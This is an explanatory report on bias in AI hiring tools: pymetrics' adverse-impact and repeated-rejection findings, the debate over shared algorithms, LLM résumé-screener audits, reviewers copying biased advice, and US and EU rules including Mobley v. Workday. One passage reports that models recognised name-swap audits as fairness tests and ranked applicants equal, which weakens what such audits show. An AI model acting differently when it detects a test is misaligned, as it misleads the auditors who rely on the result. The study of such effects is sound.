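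The researchers' own summary, Stanford HAI's *AI Hiring Tools Can Yield Racial Bias and Systemic Rejection* (2026), gives the example of a tool that favours Black applicants for warehouse jobs and rejects them for finance jobs, so that the two patterns cancel out when the jobs are pooled. Cancelling probably explains little of the actual result, because only four positions had an adverse impact on white applicants. More likely, many positions with modest gaps diluted the ones with large gaps, as in the manufacturer's case.

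The affected positions drew applications from 31% of Black applicants and 19% of Asian applicants. The summary also misstates these figures as 26% and 15%, which are shares of applications rather than applicants. The summary's claim that the tools "increase racial bias" goes beyond the evidence, because nobody knows whom these employers would have chosen without the software.

The models scored how people played online games, without seeing names, and pymetrics tried to remove disparities from each model before using it. The study still found adverse impact, so an employer can't assume that a screener is free of it just because the screener has no information about race. The adverse impact may be greater than the study found, since about 60% of applicants did not state their race.

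### Applicants whom every employer rejected

Ten percent of people who applied to four positions through pymetrics got no recommendation for any of them, compared with 4% of those who applied to ten. That 4% is only about 21 people, because 522 of the 3.4 million applicants applied to exactly ten positions.

To judge whether these rates are high, Bommasani and colleagues compared them with an independence baseline, the rate expected if an applicant's rejections at different positions were unrelated. The models rejected about 42% of applicants for an average position, so four unrelated decisions would all be rejections about 3% of the time (0.42⁴). The paper's baseline uses each position's actual rejection rate instead of this average. Repeated rejection exceeded the baseline for every number of applications.

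Shared software can cause repeated rejection in two ways. Employers sometimes used the same model (42 models were in use at more than one company), though few applicants were scored by the same one twice. More often, different models scored the same game results, which pymetrics kept for 330 days, so one bad session could count against an applicant for most of a year.

However, repeated rejection would also exceed the baseline if some applicants were less suitable than others. In an invented example, half of the applicants face a 20% chance of rejection wherever they apply and the other half face a 64% chance. The average rejection rate is still 42%, and each employer decides separately.

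| | Rejected by all four | Rejected by all ten |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone has a 42% chance of rejection | 3.1% | 0.02% |
| Half have a 20% chance, half a 64% chance | 8.5% | 0.6% |
| pymetrics applicants | 10% | 4% |

Differences between applicants can nearly explain the result for four applications, without any effect from shared software. They explain less of the result for ten, although a small group with very poor chances everywhere could account for that too. The study has no independent measure of applicants' ability, so it can't separate the effect of applicant differences from that of shared software.

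Bommasani and colleagues also examined an earlier experiment in which Kline, Rose and Walters sent about 83,000 fictitious applications to 108 large US firms. Bommasani's team treated applications with the same name and personal characteristics as coming from one applicant. Among applicants with four applications, 28.9% heard back from nobody, compared with the 33.3% expected if the outcomes were independent. Across all numbers of applications, the results fitted independence well. Bommasani's team takes this as a sign that the excess at pymetrics may be distinctive of centralised screening.

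The comparison is weaker than it looks because Kline and colleagues designed their fictitious applicants to be about equally appealing, so few differed enough in quality to be rejected repeatedly. Real applicants differ more, so separate human recruiters might well have rejected the same people too. A fairer test would follow real people as they apply to many employers that use unrelated screening methods.

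Applying more widely helped. Bommasani and colleagues had pymetrics score 939 applicants with 495 models, and at least 52 models recommended each applicant. But applicants who applied at random to positions related to their earlier choices would need 25 applications to bring the risk of being rejected everywhere below 0.1%, compared with 10 if the decisions were independent.

All these results come from one vendor's games, and the data end in 2022. They don't show how often LLM résumé screeners reject the same people, or whether pymetrics' models chose good employees.

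### The case for a shared algorithm

Hedden and Raghavan (2026), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, argue that the usual objection to monoculture is mistaken. If the number of jobs is fixed, a shared algorithm affects who is left out of work but doesn't increase how many people are. A firm whose first choice has taken another job hires the next candidate on its list, so rejection by one firm need not mean rejection by all.

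They illustrate this with three candidates and two firms that each hire one person. If both firms use the same randomly chosen ranking, a given candidate comes last, and gets no job, in two of the six possible rankings. If each firm has its own random ranking, the candidate gets no job in 12 of the 36 possible combinations, so the chance is still one in three.

This is a good answer to the claim that monoculture raises unemployment, but it is less convincing against the complaint that the same people lose every time. Hedden and Raghavan reply that any decent algorithm would consider new qualifications and recent work, and they call a system based only on fixed traits a caricature. But pymetrics came fairly close to such a system, because an applicant couldn't change her game results for 330 days, whatever she learned in the meantime.

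Applicants' control over their prospects raises concerns whether employers share one algorithm or use many. If they share one, all applicants have the same criteria to meet, which may encourage them to game the algorithm. If they use many, applicants can improve their chances of a good match by sending more applications, which favours people with the time and money to apply widely.

They take two objections about information more seriously. The first is that separate algorithms make separate mistakes, so one firm can spot a good candidate whom another has missed. In simulations with 1,000 candidates, firms with their own estimates of each candidate hired better people than firms that shared a single, equally accurate estimate. Firms that shared an average of all their estimates did slightly better still, but they would have to pool their data to produce it, which may not be practical. The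 advantage of separate algorithms shrinks if they make similar mistakes, as they may when developers train them on similar data.

The second objection is that when firms share an algorithm, the candidates it underrates may never be hired, so its errors may never be discovered. This is the selective labels problem across a whole market. In a simulation of 200 rounds of hiring from 100 candidates, separate algorithms led to better hires than a shared one and left fewer candidates misjudged. Pooling all the firms' initial information again produced the best hires. One remedy is to favour applicants whose prospects are uncertain, as Li and colleagues did in their model, but a firm has little reason to take that risk for the benefit of its competitors.

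Both objections are still reasons to avoid a single ordinary algorithm, and they concern how well firms choose rather than how many people they exclude. The simulations assume that everyone applies to every firm, which real applicants don't do.

### Why audits of LLM screeners disagree

To test an LLM for bias, researchers usually give it identical applications under different names. *Fairness Is Not Enough* (2025) and later audits report opposite results. The 2025 paper cites a 2024 study by Wilson and Caliskan in which AI models preferred résumés with white-associated names to those with Black-associated names in 85% of tests.

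*Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* found that the direction of racial bias depends on the model's age. It tested 14 models, each on 24,024 pairs of applications for real entry-level jobs. GPT-3.5 Turbo, from 2023, approved applications with white-sounding names 2.12 percentage points more often than those with Black-sounding names, a gap similar to the one Kline and colleagues found among real employers. None of the 13 later models significantly favoured white-sounding names, and nine favoured Black-sounding ones, by up to 3 points. GPT-3.5 Turbo was also the only model to favour men significantly, while most later models favoured women.

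Salary estimates show the opposite gender gap. In *Before a Human Reads the Name*, Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues (2026) had five mostly older models estimate salaries for male and female versions of 2,484 résumés. Every model gave the male versions higher estimates, by 1% to 2.8% on average. But the male versions also contained words such as "decisive", where the female versions had words such as "empathetic". A smaller test separated the effect of this wording from that of the name, title and pronouns. Where the name, title and pronouns had a detectable effect, they accounted for between a third and three-fifths of the gap, and the wording accounted for the rest.

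These studies used different models, cues and questions, so their results don't directly contradict each other. An earlier study by Nghiem and colleagues found that models favoured some groups when choosing whom to hire but penalised the same groups when setting salaries.

The form of the audit can also affect the result. Vohra and Ravikiran (2026), in *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, tested five recent models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5, on hiring, lending and medical triage. When four applications differed only in the name, only in a hobby or only in a neighbourhood, the models ranked them equal every time. When asked afterwards what the request was for, the models described it as a test of fairness or bias 89% of the time. A tie in such an obvious audit therefore reveals little about how a model would treat applicants who differ in other ways.

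In other audits, Vohra and Ravikiran disguised the test by giving the applicants different qualifications. Across all their tests, none of the 36 comparisons between groups was statistically significant after correction. Being listed first improved an applicant's position by 0.11 places out of four. This was roughly twice the largest difference between groups in those rankings, but the estimates were too uncertain to establish which effect was larger. For hiring, the data ruled out a ranking penalty of more than about 0.05 places for Black-sounding names. The study used only 12 base profiles for each field and signalled race and gender only through names.

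For recent general-purpose models, a name alone probably has a small effect, and an employer can't predict the direction of that effect without testing its own set-up. An audit that swaps names and finds no difference would not rule out adverse impact, because a screener unaffected by names can still reject one group more often through how it treats career gaps or particular colleges. AI screening can also work in a group's favour, as when the AI that scored recorded interviews ranked women and minorities higher than recruiters did.

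### Reviewers who copy biased advice

In the experiment by Wilson and colleagues on biased recommendations, people recruited online chose candidates for 16 jobs ranging from nurse practitioner to housekeeper. In each round, participants had four minutes to choose three of five candidates. Two white and two non-white men were about equally qualified, and the fifth was clearly unsuitable. Anyone who avoided the unsuitable candidate therefore had to choose two men from one group and only one from the other.

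The researchers set the bias of the AI recommendations themselves. The table gives results for high-status jobs.

| AI advice | How often the AI favoured white candidates | How often participants did |
|---|---|---|
| None | | 49% |
| Neutral | 50% | 49% |
| Moderate bias towards white candidates | 74% | 75% |
| Moderate bias against them | 26% | 25% |
| Severe bias towards white candidates | 100% | 90% |
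| Severe bias against them | 0% | 9% |

Participants copied moderate bias in the recommendations almost exactly and resisted severe bias only slightly. Some followed the recommendations even though they called them poor. Hiring experience made no clear difference. Participants who first took a test of unconscious associations between race and status chose candidates who did not fit the stereotype about 13% more often, but the individual comparisons behind that figure were not statistically significant.

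The experiment made the AI's advice easy to follow, because the four suitable candidates were about equally good and the AI never recommended the unsuitable one. It therefore shows that people don't notice or correct a bias between similar candidates, but not whether they would accept a plainly bad recommendation. Professional recruiters with a stake in the outcome might also take more care, though at 31 seconds a résumé they would have less time than the participants did.

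Reviewers could do better if they assessed candidates before seeing the AI's advice, but Wilson and colleagues did not test this. To detect bias, an employer would also have to compare selection rates over many decisions, because no single choice between two equally good candidates looks biased.

### US discrimination law and Mobley v. Workday

Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 prohibits both deliberate discrimination in employment and disparate impact, where a practice that looks neutral disadvantages a group without good reason. Showing adverse impact is only the first step in a disparate impact case. The employer can defend the practice by showing that it is job-related and necessary, and applicants can reply that a less discriminatory method would work just as well. The adverse impact at pymetrics' clients therefore does not prove that anyone broke the law.

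Federal agencies have retreated from these cases. In April 2025, President Trump ordered the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission and the Justice Department to stop using disparate impact in civil rights enforcement, according to Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action*. The order did not repeal the statute, so applicants can still sue. In *Discrimination Lawsuit Over Workday's AI Hiring Tools Can Proceed as Class Action*, the law firm Fisher Phillips said it expected more private and state cases as a result.

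The most important private case is Mobley v. Workday, which began in California in 2023. Derek Mobley alleges that Workday's screening tools discriminated against him because of his race, age and disability. Workday sells the software but doesn't employ the applicants, so the court first had to decide whether he could sue the company. Akin Gump's *Court Allows Discrimination Claims Against AI Hiring Tool to Proceed* (2026) explains that the court refused to treat Workday as an employment agency, because nothing showed that it recruited candidates. But the court accepted that Workday could be an agent of employers that had delegated rejecting and advancing applicants to it.

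In May 2025, Judge Rita Lin preliminarily approved a nationwide collective action over age discrimination. Mealey's *Judge Certifies Collective Action In Workday AI Hiring Suit* reports that the proposed collective covers people aged 40 and over who applied through Workday since 24 September 2020 and were denied recommendations. Lin reasoned that they all share the question of whether the system disadvantages people over 40. Workday can still argue later that their situations differ too much for a collective action. The pymetrics results suggest that evidence pooled across thousands of employers could understate an effect concentrated in certain jobs, which would make the plaintiffs' case harder to prove.

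Workday also argued that the disparate-impact part of federal age discrimination law protects employees but not applicants. HR Dive reports that two federal appeals courts have taken that view, but Lin did not. According to Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc.*, she refused in July 2026 to let Workday appeal immediately.

On 22 June 2026, Lin widened the case. Maatman, Brown and Underwood, in *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday’s Motion*, explain that she allowed claims under California's employment discrimination law because Workday allegedly runs its tools from its headquarters there. This could help applicants in other states. Under that law, Workday is responsible for its own conduct, whether or not its customers are liable. Lin also allowed a disability claim based on proxies, such as employment gaps due to medical leave. She dismissed an Asian American plaintiff's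 race claim because the plaintiffs had added it without permission.

All these rulings concern which claims may go forward. None decides whether Workday's tools discriminate.

### Which rules test accuracy

Most of the rules that apply to AI screening concern disparities between groups or notice to applicants. A screener can avoid disparities without being useful, since one that chose applicants at random would produce no adverse impact in the long run.

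Job seekers sued the vendor Eightfold in California in January 2026, arguing that its assessments of applicants are consumer reports under the Fair Credit Reporting Act, like the background checks that employers buy. If a court agrees, the Act would entitle applicants to know about a report, see a copy before an employer rejects them because of it, and dispute mistakes. The Act also requires reasonable procedures to ensure accuracy, but this requirement mainly concerns facts about a person, not predictions of how well they will work.

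New York City's Local Law 144, which the city began to enforce in July 2023, requires employers that use certain automated hiring tools to commission a yearly independent bias audit, publish a summary and notify applicants. The audit compares selection rates by sex and race, but the law sets no minimum ratio, so employers can keep using a tool with a low one. Bommasani and colleagues add that the city's guidance lets vendors combine data from several employers and appears to let them combine positions too. An audit that combined the manufacturer's two jobs would report the ratio of 0.83 but not the 0.70.

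Enforcement has been weak. Employers can decide whether their tools fall under the law. *Null Compliance* (2024), by Wright and colleagues, found published audits from only 18 of 391 employers. The New York State Comptroller reported in December 2025 that the city had found one case of non-compliance among 32 companies, while state auditors found at least 17 potential cases in the same group.

State laws on AI in hiring vary. Since January 2026, Illinois has prohibited employers from using AI in ways that have a discriminatory effect and required them to tell applicants when they use it. California's rules, in force since October 2025, apply existing discrimination law to automated tools, require employers to keep records for four years, and make an employer's bias testing relevant to its defence. A Texas law, in force since January 2026, prohibits only intentional discrimination with AI,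 so a disparity between groups is not enough to violate it.

The European Union's AI Act goes furthest on accuracy. It classes recruitment software as high-risk, so providers will have to check their data for bias, allow for human oversight, and reach and declare an appropriate level of accuracy. Employers will have to tell applicants that they are using such software. These duties were due to apply from August 2026, but an amendment postponed them to 2 December 2027 (National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026).

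| Rule | Disparity between groups | Notice to applicants | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| US disparate-impact law | Yes | No | Only when an employer has to justify adverse impact |
| Fair Credit Reporting Act, if it applies | No | Yes | Mainly the facts in the report |
| New York City | Published, with no minimum ratio | Yes | No |
| Illinois | Yes | Yes | No |
| California employment rules | Yes | No | Only as part of a defence |
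| Texas | Only if intentional | No | No |
| EU AI Act, from December 2027 | Checks for bias in data | Yes | Yes |

Even the EU requirement allows weak evidence, because the Act doesn't define accuracy in hiring as predicting job performance. A provider might instead report how closely its scores match recruiters' ratings. Human oversight will also achieve little if reviewers copy the system's biased advice.
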